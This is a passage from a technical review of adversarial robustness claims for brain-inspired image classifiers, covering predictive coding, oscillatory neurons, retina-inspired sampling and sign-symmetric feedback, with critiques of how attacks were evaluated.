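In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and the differences between predicted and actual activity drive both settling and learning. Neuroscientists proposed it as a theory of the visual cortex, in which higher areas predict what lower areas will receive. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (Stenlund, 2025) describes this original form. Layer l has activity xₗ, which the layer above predicts as f(Wₗxₗ₊₁). The prediction error is εₗ = xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₊₁), and the energy is half the sum of all squared errors.

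During settling, the weights stay fixed and each layer's activity changes by

Δxₗ = −γ · (εₗ − Wₗ₋₁ᵀ(f′ ⊙ εₗ₋₁))

where γ is the step size. The first term moves the activity towards what the layer above predicts. The second moves it towards values that would predict the layer below more accurately. After settling, the weights learn from the remaining error:

ΔWₗ = η · (f′ ⊙ εₗ) xₗ₊₁ᵀ

The weight update is local, but the activity update contains a transposed weight matrix, so this form also requires weight transport. Some versions instead use separate feedback connections that learn by a matching rule.

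Most image classifiers trained this way reverse the direction, so that each layer predicts the next one up. Take one input x = 1, one hidden neuron and weights of 0.5 again. An ordinary forward pass gives h = 0.5 and an output of 0.25. In training, the program fixes the output at its target, 1, and lets h settle. The energy is

E = ½(h − 0.5)² + ½(1 − 0.5h)²

It is lowest at h = 0.8. The hidden neuron is then 0.3 above its prediction and the output is 0.6 above its own, so the first weight rises by 0.3 × 1 × η = 0.3η and the second by 0.6 × 0.8 × η = 0.48η. Backpropagation would have raised both by 0.375η. The two rules both raise the weights but by different amounts, so they could lead to different solutions.

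When such a network classifies a new image, nothing fixes its output, so an ordinary forward pass makes every prediction error zero, which is the lowest possible energy. Kerjan and colleagues therefore classify images with a single pass. These networks settle only during training, so settling cannot remove a perturbation at test time.

Networks that predict downwards have to settle to find a label. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz, 2025) gave its networks 100 steps to do this. Networks that predict only downwards classify poorly, but one that predicts in both directions was about as accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST as one that predicts only upwards.

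### Robustness tests of predictive coding

The best-tested predictive coding networks keep weights learned by backpropagation. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) froze the weights of two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, and added feedback connections trained to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. An image first passes through the network as usual. At each later step, a layer's new activity combines the signal from below, the prediction from above, its own previous activity and a correction that reduces the reconstruction error.

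At step 0, the modified network gives the same answers as the original, so any later change in robustness comes from the settling and the feedback connections. For the adversarial tests, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every step. They attacked each step with two iterative gradient methods. They also attacked EfficientNetB0 on 100 images with a method that needs only the network's output labels. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later steps, although at a few perturbation sizes they succeeded more often. The gains were small, and Choksi and colleagues say their networks remain far from the best defences.

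The feedback was more useful against random noise. Over successive steps, the internal activity for a noisy image moved closer to the activity for the clean one. However, the networks did no better overall on a standard set of 19 corruptions with their preset parameters, and improved only after tuning. Alamia, Choksi and Mozafari (2021) trained each network's feedback strength in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, and found that the networks relied on feedback more as the noise increased.

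Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) make a larger claim in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*. They used a predictive coding network to clean images before a separate classifier labelled them. On MNIST, they tested it on adversarial examples that had all fooled the classifier. After cleaning, a fully connected classifier labelled 81% of them correctly and a convolutional one 84%. They summarise the improvement as about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10.

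But the attacks targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step would include it when computing the gradient, as Croce and colleagues did with similar defences. The main results also cover only images that the predictive coding network had classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 74% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result applies to less than a quarter of the test images.

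More recent studies have mostly examined speed, depth and other kinds of stability. *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) uses "robustness" to mean that weights stay near a solution when disturbed during training. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) tests the effect of random noise in the weights and activities. The network tolerated moderate noise, but deeper versions were much less tolerant of noise in their activities, which built up from layer to layer. Neither kind of robustness protects against deliberately altered images.

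### Better weights or a fading perturbation

A settling network might be robust because its learning rule found better weights, or because settling at test time removes part of the perturbation. The comparison by Mansingh and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because their two main networks differed in both learning rule and settling. The ordinary network also used batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer.

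Researchers could test the rule by training the same settling network twice, once with equilibrium propagation and once by backpropagation through the settling steps, and running the same attacks on both. An even simpler experiment would use a network that predicts upwards. It classifies images with the same kind of forward pass whether it is trained by predictive coding or by backpropagation, so standard AutoAttack would work on both versions. Kerjan and colleagues have trained such pairs on several datasets, with nearly equal accuracy even on ImageNet. No one seems to have published a robustness comparison of this kind.

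Tests of settling alone have given mixed results. The frozen networks of Choksi and colleagues became slightly more robust. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that RAFT, a network that estimates motion in video, resisted white-box attacks better when it refined its estimate more times. RAFT is not an image classifier, and a longer sequence of steps can also weaken the attacker's gradient, so the result does not transfer directly. Yang and colleagues trained an equilibrium network on clean images by backpropagation, and its accuracy was 92.53% on clean images and 0% under PGD. With adversarial training and suitable attacks, their equilibrium networks were about as robust as ordinary networks of the same size. Settling to an equilibrium is therefore not enough by itself, though Yang and colleagues' networks do not minimise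 an energy as those of Mansingh and colleagues do.

Mansingh and colleagues varied the number of settling steps and found that accuracy under attack was higher with fewer steps. If they also read the network's answer after those few steps, then further settling made the network less robust, contrary to their explanation. If they let the network settle fully before reading its answer, the result shows only that an attack computed through too few steps is weak. Their description fits either procedure. Reporting robust accuracy at every step, each under an attack designed for that step, would show whether settling makes the network more robust.

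### The computation that settling takes

For each training update on CIFAR-10, Mansingh and colleagues let the network settle for 250 steps in the free phase and 30 in each of the two nudged phases, or 310 in all. In each step, every layer receives signals from below and above, which takes about as much computation as two forward passes. An update therefore takes roughly 620 forward passes per image, about 200 times the compute of ordinary training. Ten-step TRADES takes nine times as much as ordinary training. Their training run took ten hours, even with optimised code.

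The network also has to settle each time it makes a prediction. If 70 steps are enough, as the attack results suggest, each prediction takes about 140 forward passes, compared with one for an adversarially trained network. This version of equilibrium propagation therefore uses more computation than adversarial training both before and after deployment.

Predictive coding can require much less settling. According to *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020), each settling step takes about as much computation as a backward pass, so N steps make training roughly N times slower. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) reports that early convolutional versions used 100 to 200 steps per update. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that the best number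 of steps is equal to or slightly larger than the number of layers.

If we count two forward passes per step and two more for the initial pass and the weight update, a five-layer network with five steps takes 12 forward passes per image, four times as many as ordinary training. With 12 steps it takes 26, about the same as ten-step TRADES training. One-step adversarial training takes only 5. Ganjidoost and Orchard's cleaning network was much slower to train, taking six hours on a tenth of the training images, while the classifiers it protected took five minutes.

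The 2021 study also describes a variant that needs only slightly more computation than backpropagation but computes exactly the same weight updates. From the same starting weights and data, it therefore produces the same network, with the same adversarial examples. A predictive coding rule can improve robustness only to the extent that its updates differ from backpropagation's.

These counts apply to ordinary processors, which must simulate the settling one step at a time. In a suitable physical circuit, currents or voltages could settle by themselves. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) explores this possibility for predictive coding. Kerjan and colleagues are unsure whether such circuits could be efficient. The networks that Mansingh and colleagues attacked ran on graphics processors.

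## Oscillating neurons: brain-inspired architecture trained by backpropagation

The strongest recent robustness result without adversarial training comes from a network whose neurons behave like coupled oscillators. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, higher than the figures it lists for two leading adversarially trained networks. The method, Oscillatory Predictive Learning, draws on the brain for its architecture and part of its training objective, but it trains all the weights with ordinary backpropagation. If the result holds up, it could therefore show that a brain-inspired design makes adversarial training unnecessary, but not that a biological learning rule provides robustness.

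Like the settling networks, this one updates its activity repeatedly before producing an output, but it stops after nine updates, whether or not it has reached equilibrium.

### How the oscillators work

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced the neurons that Habibi and colleagues use. Neighbouring neurons in the brain tend to synchronise their activity, and the Kuramoto model from physics describes how oscillators fall into step. In its original form, each oscillator has a phase θ, like the angle of a clock hand, which changes at the rate

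ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its coupling to oscillator j. A positive coupling pulls the two hands together, and a negative one pushes them to point in opposite directions.

Miyato and colleagues replace the clock hand with a vector xᵢ of length 1 that contains N numbers. N is called the oscillator dimension, and N = 2 corresponds to the original clock hand. Each update begins by adding up the forces on the oscillator:

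fᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ

The term cᵢ comes from the image or the previous layer, and the sum comes from nearby oscillators. The program then removes the part of the force that points along the oscillator itself, an operation called projection, and takes a step of size γ:

pᵢ = fᵢ − (fᵢ · xᵢ) xᵢ  and  xᵢ ← normalise(xᵢ + γ(Ωᵢxᵢ + pᵢ))

The matrix Ωᵢ provides the natural rotation, and "normalise" scales the result back to length 1. Training sets the couplings and rotations.

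For example, suppose an oscillator at (1, 0) receives a force of (0.6, 0.8), with γ = 1 and no natural rotation. The projection leaves (0, 0.8). Adding this to the oscillator's position gives (1, 0.8), which becomes (0.78, 0.62) after scaling to unit length. The oscillator has turned 39° towards the force, which points at 53°.

After the last update, a readout step forms weighted sums of the oscillators and passes the lengths of these sums to the next layer. A sum is long when its oscillators point in compatible directions, so its length reflects how well they agree. The main network of Habibi and colleagues has three layers, each with 64 two-dimensional oscillators at every position and three updates.

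Habibi and colleagues suggest that the coupling limits the effect of a perturbation because neighbours can correct a disturbed oscillator. This is plausible when only a few oscillators are disturbed, but an adversarial perturbation can change every pixel, and the attacker chooses the changes so that their effects add up.

### Pretraining by prediction

Before the network learns to classify, Habibi and colleagues pretrain it without labels, using a method called X-PhiNet. X-PhiNet makes two randomly altered versions of each training image, and the network encodes both. A small additional network learns to predict the encoding of one version from the encoding of the other. A second one takes that prediction as input and learns to predict the encoding of the unaltered image. These two predictors are modelled on CA3 and CA1, two regions of the hippocampus.

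The program also keeps a slowly updated copy of the main network. After each update, the copy's weights become a mix of 99% their old values and 1% the main network's current values. After 400 epochs of pretraining, Habibi and colleagues keep the copy, add a classification layer and train the result on labelled images for another 400 epochs. Neither stage uses adversarial examples.

### Results on CIFAR

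The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The attack is AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, with ε = 8/255.

| Network in Habibi and colleagues' tests | Clean | AutoAttack-rand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with predictive pretraining | 82.04 | 0.17 |
| Oscillators without pretraining | 84.99 | 64.98 |
| Oscillators with predictive pretraining | 86.81 | 76.63 |
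| The same with oscillator dimension 4 | 92.06 | 0.03 |

Pretraining did not improve an ordinary network's robustness but added almost 12 points to the oscillator network's. The 76.63% figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 50.44%.

The biological details of the pretraining seem to matter little. In a separate comparison, Habibi and colleagues measured 76.56% robust accuracy with PhiNet pretraining and 74.80% with SimSiam, a similar method that does not model the hippocampus. With a third method, BYOL, robust accuracy was 46.15%, well below that of the oscillators without pretraining.

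Some of the results are less stable than the small standard deviation suggests. In an exploratory series, two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. Either the runs differed in some way that isn't listed, or training sometimes fails to produce the robustness.

### Averaging over randomness

The oscillators start each prediction in random positions, so the same image can produce different scores, and different gradients, each time. An attacker who uses the gradient from a single run may be following noise. The standard remedy, which Athalye and colleagues called expectation over transformation, is to average the gradient over K runs with different random values r:

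g = (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(x, y, rₖ)

The noise in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Suppose the noise in one pixel's gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation five times the size of the true gradient. A single run then gives the correct sign 58% of the time, while averaging 20 runs raises this to 81% and averaging 100 runs raises it to 98%. Averaging slows the attack because each step needs K forward and backward passes.

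Habibi and colleagues used K = 20. AutoAttack-rand consists of two versions of PGD with this averaging and omits the other attacks in the standard set, including the gradient-free Square Attack. The 76.63% is therefore not directly comparable with the 73.71% and 75.28% of the two adversarially trained networks, which were tested against all four standard attacks. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the RobustBench figures only as context. The best earlier randomised defence on their list, which cleans images with a diffusion model, has 71.29%.

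*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) shows how far AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a randomised network. The researchers placed a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch and at a very low learning rate. The combined network was fully differentiable and kept its clean accuracy, but its gradients were nearly useless to an attacker. Square Attack still worked to some extent on a single combined network, but it stopped working when they put three in an ensemble and picked one at random for each prediction. One of these ensembles, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

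Boytsov and colleagues also point out that RobustBench does not accept randomised models, and that the attacks in AutoAttack-rand all rely on gradients, so they can fail when gradients are masked.

Randomness is not the main reason for the oscillator network's high score, however. Habibi and colleagues trained a version with fixed starting positions and slightly different pretraining settings, and it reached 85.25% clean accuracy and 76.81% robust accuracy. The published score for this version comes from the same protocol as the others, but anyone could easily settle the question of comparability by running the standard AutoAttack on it.

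### A transfer attack that does more damage

Habibi and colleagues ran several more attacks on the main network at 8/255. PGD with five restarts and K = 5 left 79.80% accuracy after 10 steps, 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. The steady decline suggests that the gradients contain some useful information. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 81.81%. Habibi and colleagues take this as another good sign, since gradient-based attacks should do more damage.

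The Square Attack result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack keeps changes that raise the loss, and in a randomised network the loss can also rise by chance. Boytsov and colleagues found that randomisation easily defeats such attacks. Testing the version with fixed starting positions would avoid this problem.

The transfer attack is the clearest sign that the white-box results overestimate the network's robustness. Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD and tried them on the oscillator network. Accuracy fell to 70.59%, six points below the AutoAttack-rand figure, although the attack used nothing from the target network. Transfer was also the stronger attack when they limited the L2 norm of the perturbation to 0.5, leaving 78.52% accuracy compared with 82.11% for PGD on the network itself. As with Akrout's networks, the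 white-box attacks must have missed adversarial examples within the budget.

An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack. AutoAttack-rand removed about 10 points of accuracy and the transfer attack about 16. If the two attacks succeeded on entirely different images, roughly 60% of images would survive both, and if the images overlapped completely, 70.59% would. The measured robustness is therefore between those figures, and no one has yet designed an attack for this network.

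The transfer results also cast doubt on the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy from 64.98% to 76.63% under AutoAttack-rand, but only from 67.05% to 70.59% under the transfer attack, and about half of that smaller gain could come from higher clean accuracy. Pretraining may have done more to hinder gradient-based attacks than to make the network robust.

Habibi and colleagues similarly do not treat the headline figure as a lower bound on robustness, and they write that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce it further. All their tests with a per-pixel limit used 8/255, so they did not check whether accuracy falls to zero as that limit increases.

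### The collapse at dimension 4

When Habibi and colleagues raised the oscillator dimension from 2 to 4, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell from 76.63% to 0.03%. The five pretrained networks with dimension 4 in their main comparison had at most 4.01% robust accuracy, and another without pretraining had 0.05%.

Miyato and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier. One of their networks had 91.23% clean accuracy and 51.56% robust accuracy with dimension 2, but 93.51% and 0.00% with dimension 4.

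Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators constrain one another so tightly that single features cannot follow the attacker's gradient, while four dimensions leave room for a perturbation to avoid this constraint. But the number of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. When Miyato and colleagues kept the oscillators coupled and two-dimensional and removed only the projection from the update, robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.9%.

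The geometry of the update suggests another possibility, that strong forces combined with projection can make oscillators swing back and forth. If a force of length 5 points 20° away from the oscillator and γ = 1, the projected force has length 5 × sin 20° = 1.71. It turns the oscillator by 60°, which overshoots the force's direction by 40°. Without the projection, the same force would turn the oscillator by only 17°, and no force could make it overshoot. Because of these swings, a tiny change in the image can have large and erratic effects on single oscillators. The final answer pools many oscillators and might hardly change, but a gradient computed through nine such updates could be useless to an attacker.

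Miyato and colleagues report that the oscillators fluctuate noisily at dimension 2. But nobody seems to have measured the forces in the trained networks, so this explanation is untested.

Internal noise could also make a network truly more robust, as training on noisy images does. A ResNet that Miyato and colleagues trained on noisy images had 83.9% clean accuracy and 25.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The oscillator network had similar clean accuracy but 64.9% robust accuracy, so either the oscillators improve robustness much more than ordinary noise does, or the attack missed many adversarial examples.

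### What the training cost

Habibi and colleagues estimate that training their main network took 3.99 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations on a single graphics processor. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network took 1.43 × 10²¹, or 358 times as many. The estimate leaves out failed runs and the search for good settings.

Any small network would use little computation compared with such a large run. Training the oscillator network on labels alone took 1.19 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the full method takes 3.4 times as many. Counted in forward passes, one-step adversarial training takes only about 1.7 times as much computation as standard training, and seven-step PGD training takes 5.7 times as much. The fairest comparison of computation would be with one-step adversarial training of the same oscillator network.

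The oscillators also add some computation to every prediction. In tests by Miyato and colleagues, an oscillator network took 13.6 milliseconds to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8.8 for a similar network that repeated ordinary convolutions.

### Borrowing from the eye

Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020) had earlier borrowed from the eye instead of from brain rhythms. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, they tested two networks, also trained by backpropagation. The "retinal" network sampled the image densely around a fixation point and more sparsely further away, as the retina does. The "cortical" network took crops of several sizes around the point, shrank them all to the size of the smallest and processed them in separate branches. Both networks averaged their scores over five fixation points.

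The gains were modest. Depending on the dataset and attack, accuracy improved by about 0 to 30 points for budgets up to 0.02 (roughly 5/255) and hardly at all for larger ones. The retinal network lost almost no clean accuracy. On ImageNet it scored 62.90%, compared with 59.46% for a standard network and 56.32% for the cortical network.

Most of the attacks used only five PGD steps. But Vuyyuru and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole sampling process, and the advantage stayed about the same with 20 steps. It was also larger under PGD than under FGSM. These checks make a small real gain plausible, though each prediction requires five forward passes.

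Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported far more robustness. They were inspired by microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that constantly shift the image on the retina. Their network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions at once, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from several layers, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected.

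A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It rescales the scores so no single layer or class can dominate, then uses the third-highest score for each class. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of three such networks reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack-rand. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 128 test images, so its standard error is about four percentage points.

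Attacks on the network also produced changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that networks with this property are usually robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single networks with the published code and attacked them more carefully. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, caused mainly by the randomness. They also altered the network so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found only 60% of these examples.

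The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack at ε = 8/255. All figures are percentages for 100 test images.

| Attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with averaging over randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
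| The same, with more averaging and another loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple mean in a copy of the network, attacking the copy and using the resulting images against the original network. CrossMax had masked the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Averaging over more samples per step helped up to about 100, five times as many as Habibi and colleagues used. Some of the successful perturbations were interpretable, so interpretability does not guarantee robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that arguments from human vision can help designers build intuition but are not reliable evidence that a defence works.

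Their first version contained a serious error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's result, so the total change could far exceed the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the budget. The table comes from the corrected version, which saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate program. Fort maintains that the defence keeps some robustness within the proper budget, which is consistent with 11%.

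### Tests that oscillatory networks still need

No one seems to have published an independent test of oscillatory image classifiers, but results for related designs are discouraging. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* examines networks whose activity, like that of the oscillators, follows a differential equation. One had 62.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.24% for a similar network trained with TRADES. But the equation solver had masked the gradients, and attacks that depend less on them, including the gradient-free SPSA, still worked. *Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) describes a design that masks gradients on purpose, using steep gradients inside oscillating spiking neurons to make attacks less effective.

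The methods of Zhang and colleagues would be easy to adapt to the oscillators. An attacker could copy the trained network, reduce the step size or remove the projection in the copy, attack the copy, and transfer the resulting images to the original. The networks with dimension 4 would also be a good source of transfer attacks, because they share most of their design with the robust-looking network and gradient attacks on them almost always succeed. Images made on an ordinary ResNet-50, which is much less similar, already did more damage than AutoAttack-rand.

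## Sign-symmetric feedback and the step to larger networks

Most robustness claims for biologically inspired learning rules come from small networks trained on small images. A useful replacement for adversarial training also has to work on photographs. Networks trained with feedback alignment, the simplest rule without weight transport, classify photographs badly. Sign-symmetric feedback, which sends the error backwards through weights with the same signs as the forward weights but not the same sizes, does much better. Two 2025 studies used it in larger networks and reported big gains in robustness, but the results of their own gradient-free attacks do not support those claims.

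### Keeping the signs and discarding the sizes

*How Important is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?* (Liao, Leibo and Poggio, 2015) introduced the idea. Sign-symmetric rules replace backpropagation's transposed forward weights, Wᵀ, with

V = M ⊙ sign(Wᵀ)

where M contains only positive numbers. In uniform sign-concordant feedback (uSF), all entries of M are the same. Fixed random-magnitude feedback (frSF) draws random entries once, before training, and batchwise random-magnitude feedback (brSF) draws new ones after every weight update. All three variants still need some weight transport. Whenever a forward weight changes sign, the matching feedback weight has to change too, so a brain would still have to copy one bit of information per synapse.

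A small example shows how this differs from exact and random feedback. Suppose two hidden neurons feed two outputs, the first through weights of 0.8 and −0.3, as in the earlier examples, and the second through weights of 0.1 and 0.6. The output errors are again 0.5 and −0.5. Each row of the feedback matrix corresponds to one hidden neuron.

| Feedback | Feedback matrix | Error signals | Angle from exact signal |
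|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (0.8, −0.3), (0.1, 0.6) | 0.55, −0.25 | 0° |
| Signs only | (1, −1), (1, 1) | 1.00, 0.00 | 24° |
| Signs with random sizes | (0.4, −0.9), (0.7, 0.3) | 0.65, 0.20 | 42° |
| Random | (0.2, 0.6), (−0.7, 0.4) | −0.20, −0.55 | 86° |

A feedback matrix with the correct signs can still produce a wrong error signal. The second neuron receives no error when the matrix contains only signs, and an error with the wrong sign when the weights have random sizes. But the signals taken together point in roughly the right direction from the first update, whereas with feedback alignment this happens only after the forward weights adapt.

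In a large layer with normally distributed weights, the cosine similarity between Wᵀ and its signs is √(2/π), or about 0.80. The misalignment grows with each layer the error passes through, so after eight layers of random weights, the similarity between the error signal and the true gradient would be about 0.8⁸, or 0.16. An attacker who used this signal to change the pixels would get the right direction for only about 55% of them, compared with 50% by guessing. Real networks should have closer alignment, because trained weights are not random and skip connections shorten the path. Still, sign-symmetric feedback can be good enough for training but much less useful for an attack.

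To make the rule work well, Liao and colleagues needed batch normalisation and Batch Manhattan, which keeps only the sign of each weight update. With both, uSF had an error of 19.29% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.75% for backpropagation and 24.35% for random feedback, each with batch normalisation. uSF had a lower error than backpropagation on five of the ten datasets in this comparison. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout later managed without Batch Manhattan by starting the forward and feedback weights at similar sizes.

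### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

The table shows the percentage of test images that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's networks misclassified. The networks were LeNet for MNIST, ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.91 | 8.63 | 30.39 |
| uSF | 0.94 | 10.05 | 34.97 |
| frSF | 0.97 | 11.20 | 36.50 |
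| brSF | 0.91 | 11.02 | 37.21 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 1.61 | 45.94 | 82.45 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.70 | 32.16 | 85.25 |

Feedback alignment is less than one point worse than backpropagation on MNIST but 55 points worse on ImageNet, a gap nobody could have predicted from the MNIST results. The sign-symmetric rules stay within seven points of backpropagation throughout. The ImageNet figures agree with those in *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which had already compared sign-symmetric feedback with feedback alignment on ImageNet and also tested both on object detection.

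In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) tested two ways to learn feedback weights without copying the forward weights. One was weight mirrors, which Srinivasan and colleagues later added to PEPITA, and the other was based on a 1994 proposal by Kolen and Pollack. On ImageNet, both beat sign-symmetric feedback and came close to backpropagation.

Hebbian learning is much further behind. A multilayer version of SoftHebb, in which neurons compete softly, classifies 27.3% of ImageNet images correctly. Predictive coding trained with equilibrium propagation came close to backpropagation in work by Kerjan and colleagues. Published robustness tests of PEPITA go no further than CIFAR-100.

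These figures limit the accuracy that these methods could reach under attack on ImageNet. The free-trained 50-layer network of Shafahi and colleagues classified 31.8% of images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255. SoftHebb, feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment all score lower than that on unattacked images, so they would trail this low-compute form of adversarial training even if attacks didn't lower their accuracy at all.

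### What small benchmarks hide

MNIST makes robustness unusually easy because nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a background pixel is 0.05, an ink pixel is 0.95 and ε = 0.3. After the attack, the background pixel is at most 0.35 and the ink pixel at least 0.65. A first layer that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 would remove the perturbation, and a network can learn something close to this rounding with ordinary weights and biases. On a photograph, this rounding would destroy the shading that the classifier needs. The MNIST results for SoftHebb and PEPITA are therefore weak evidence of robustness on photographs, even if the attacks worked properly.

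A rule might also look robust on CIFAR-10 only because its networks have low clean accuracy and have not yet learned the features that make better classifiers vulnerable. The PEPITA networks selected for robustness classified about 42% of clean images correctly, and SoftHebb's single layer about 50%. A classifier at that level can rely largely on coarse features, such as the average colour of a large area, which an attack at 8/255 can shift by at most 8/255. To reach 95% accuracy, a network probably has to use finer details that are easier to change.

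Many of these networks also have a single hidden layer, which limits how much a perturbation can grow. If each layer can make a perturbation up to 1.5 times as large, twenty layers can make it more than 3,000 times as large. A rule that keeps one layer's weights moderate, as the Krotov–Hopfield rule does, may not be enough to limit the growth across twenty layers.

Larger images also give the attacker more values to change. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 colour values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. In Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, the effect of an attack grows with the number of inputs, n, and with the average size of the weights. Standard initialisation makes that size shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the effect still grows with √n, or about sevenfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

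### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, avoided the problem of low accuracy by starting with three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet by backpropagation (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18). They gave each network a new output layer and trained all the weights for another 10 to 20 epochs with either backpropagation or a sign-symmetric rule. Sign-symmetric fine-tuning takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

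They tested classification on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and two collections of everyday photographs, MS COCO and NUS-WIDE. They also tested image retrieval, in which the network turns each image into a 32-bit code and looks for images with similar codes. They attacked the classifiers with FGSM and five-step PGD, using perturbation budgets (ε) from 0.001 to 0.5. ResNet-18 fine-tuned with backpropagation fell to 0% accuracy by ε = 0.1, while the sign-symmetric versions declined gradually. In several configurations the gap reached 71.88 points.

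The retrieval tests used two attacks designed to change an image's code. The score was mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks relevant images above irrelevant ones. At ε = 0.5 on ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 scored about 12% after fine-tuning with backpropagation and about 40% with sign-symmetric rules. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same grey, giving them all the same code. With 100 classes, the score would then be about 1%. The attack was therefore much weaker than it could have been on the backpropagation network, and weaker still on the sign-symmetric ones.

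Berriche and colleagues attribute the robustness to approximate gradients that "obfuscate" the exact ones. This explanation only makes sense if the attacks computed their gradients through the sign-symmetric feedback, as the early attacks on feedback alignment did through random feedback. This mistake is easy to make because an attack library gets the gradient from the deep-learning software, and in a library such as BioTorch the layers' backward pass uses the substitute feedback weights. Unless the researcher restores the true weights, the attack uses the substitutes too. Lin and Sengupta's hybrid attack would avoid this. Berriche and colleagues report no such test, though they suggest that later work should develop attacks tailored to these rules.

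Berriche and colleagues also ran two attacks that use only the network's final labels. The Boundary Attack starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original. HopSkipJump is similar but estimates the gradient from the labels. Neither attack showed a consistent advantage for any rule. On CIFAR-10, for example, HopSkipJump left ResNet-18 with 15.6% accuracy after backpropagation, 18.7% after uSF and frSF, and 12.5% after brSF. They expected this and present it as evidence that their method hinders gradient-based attacks specifically. But a defence that stops only gradient-based attacks is gradient masking, and here an attacker who has the weights can undo it.

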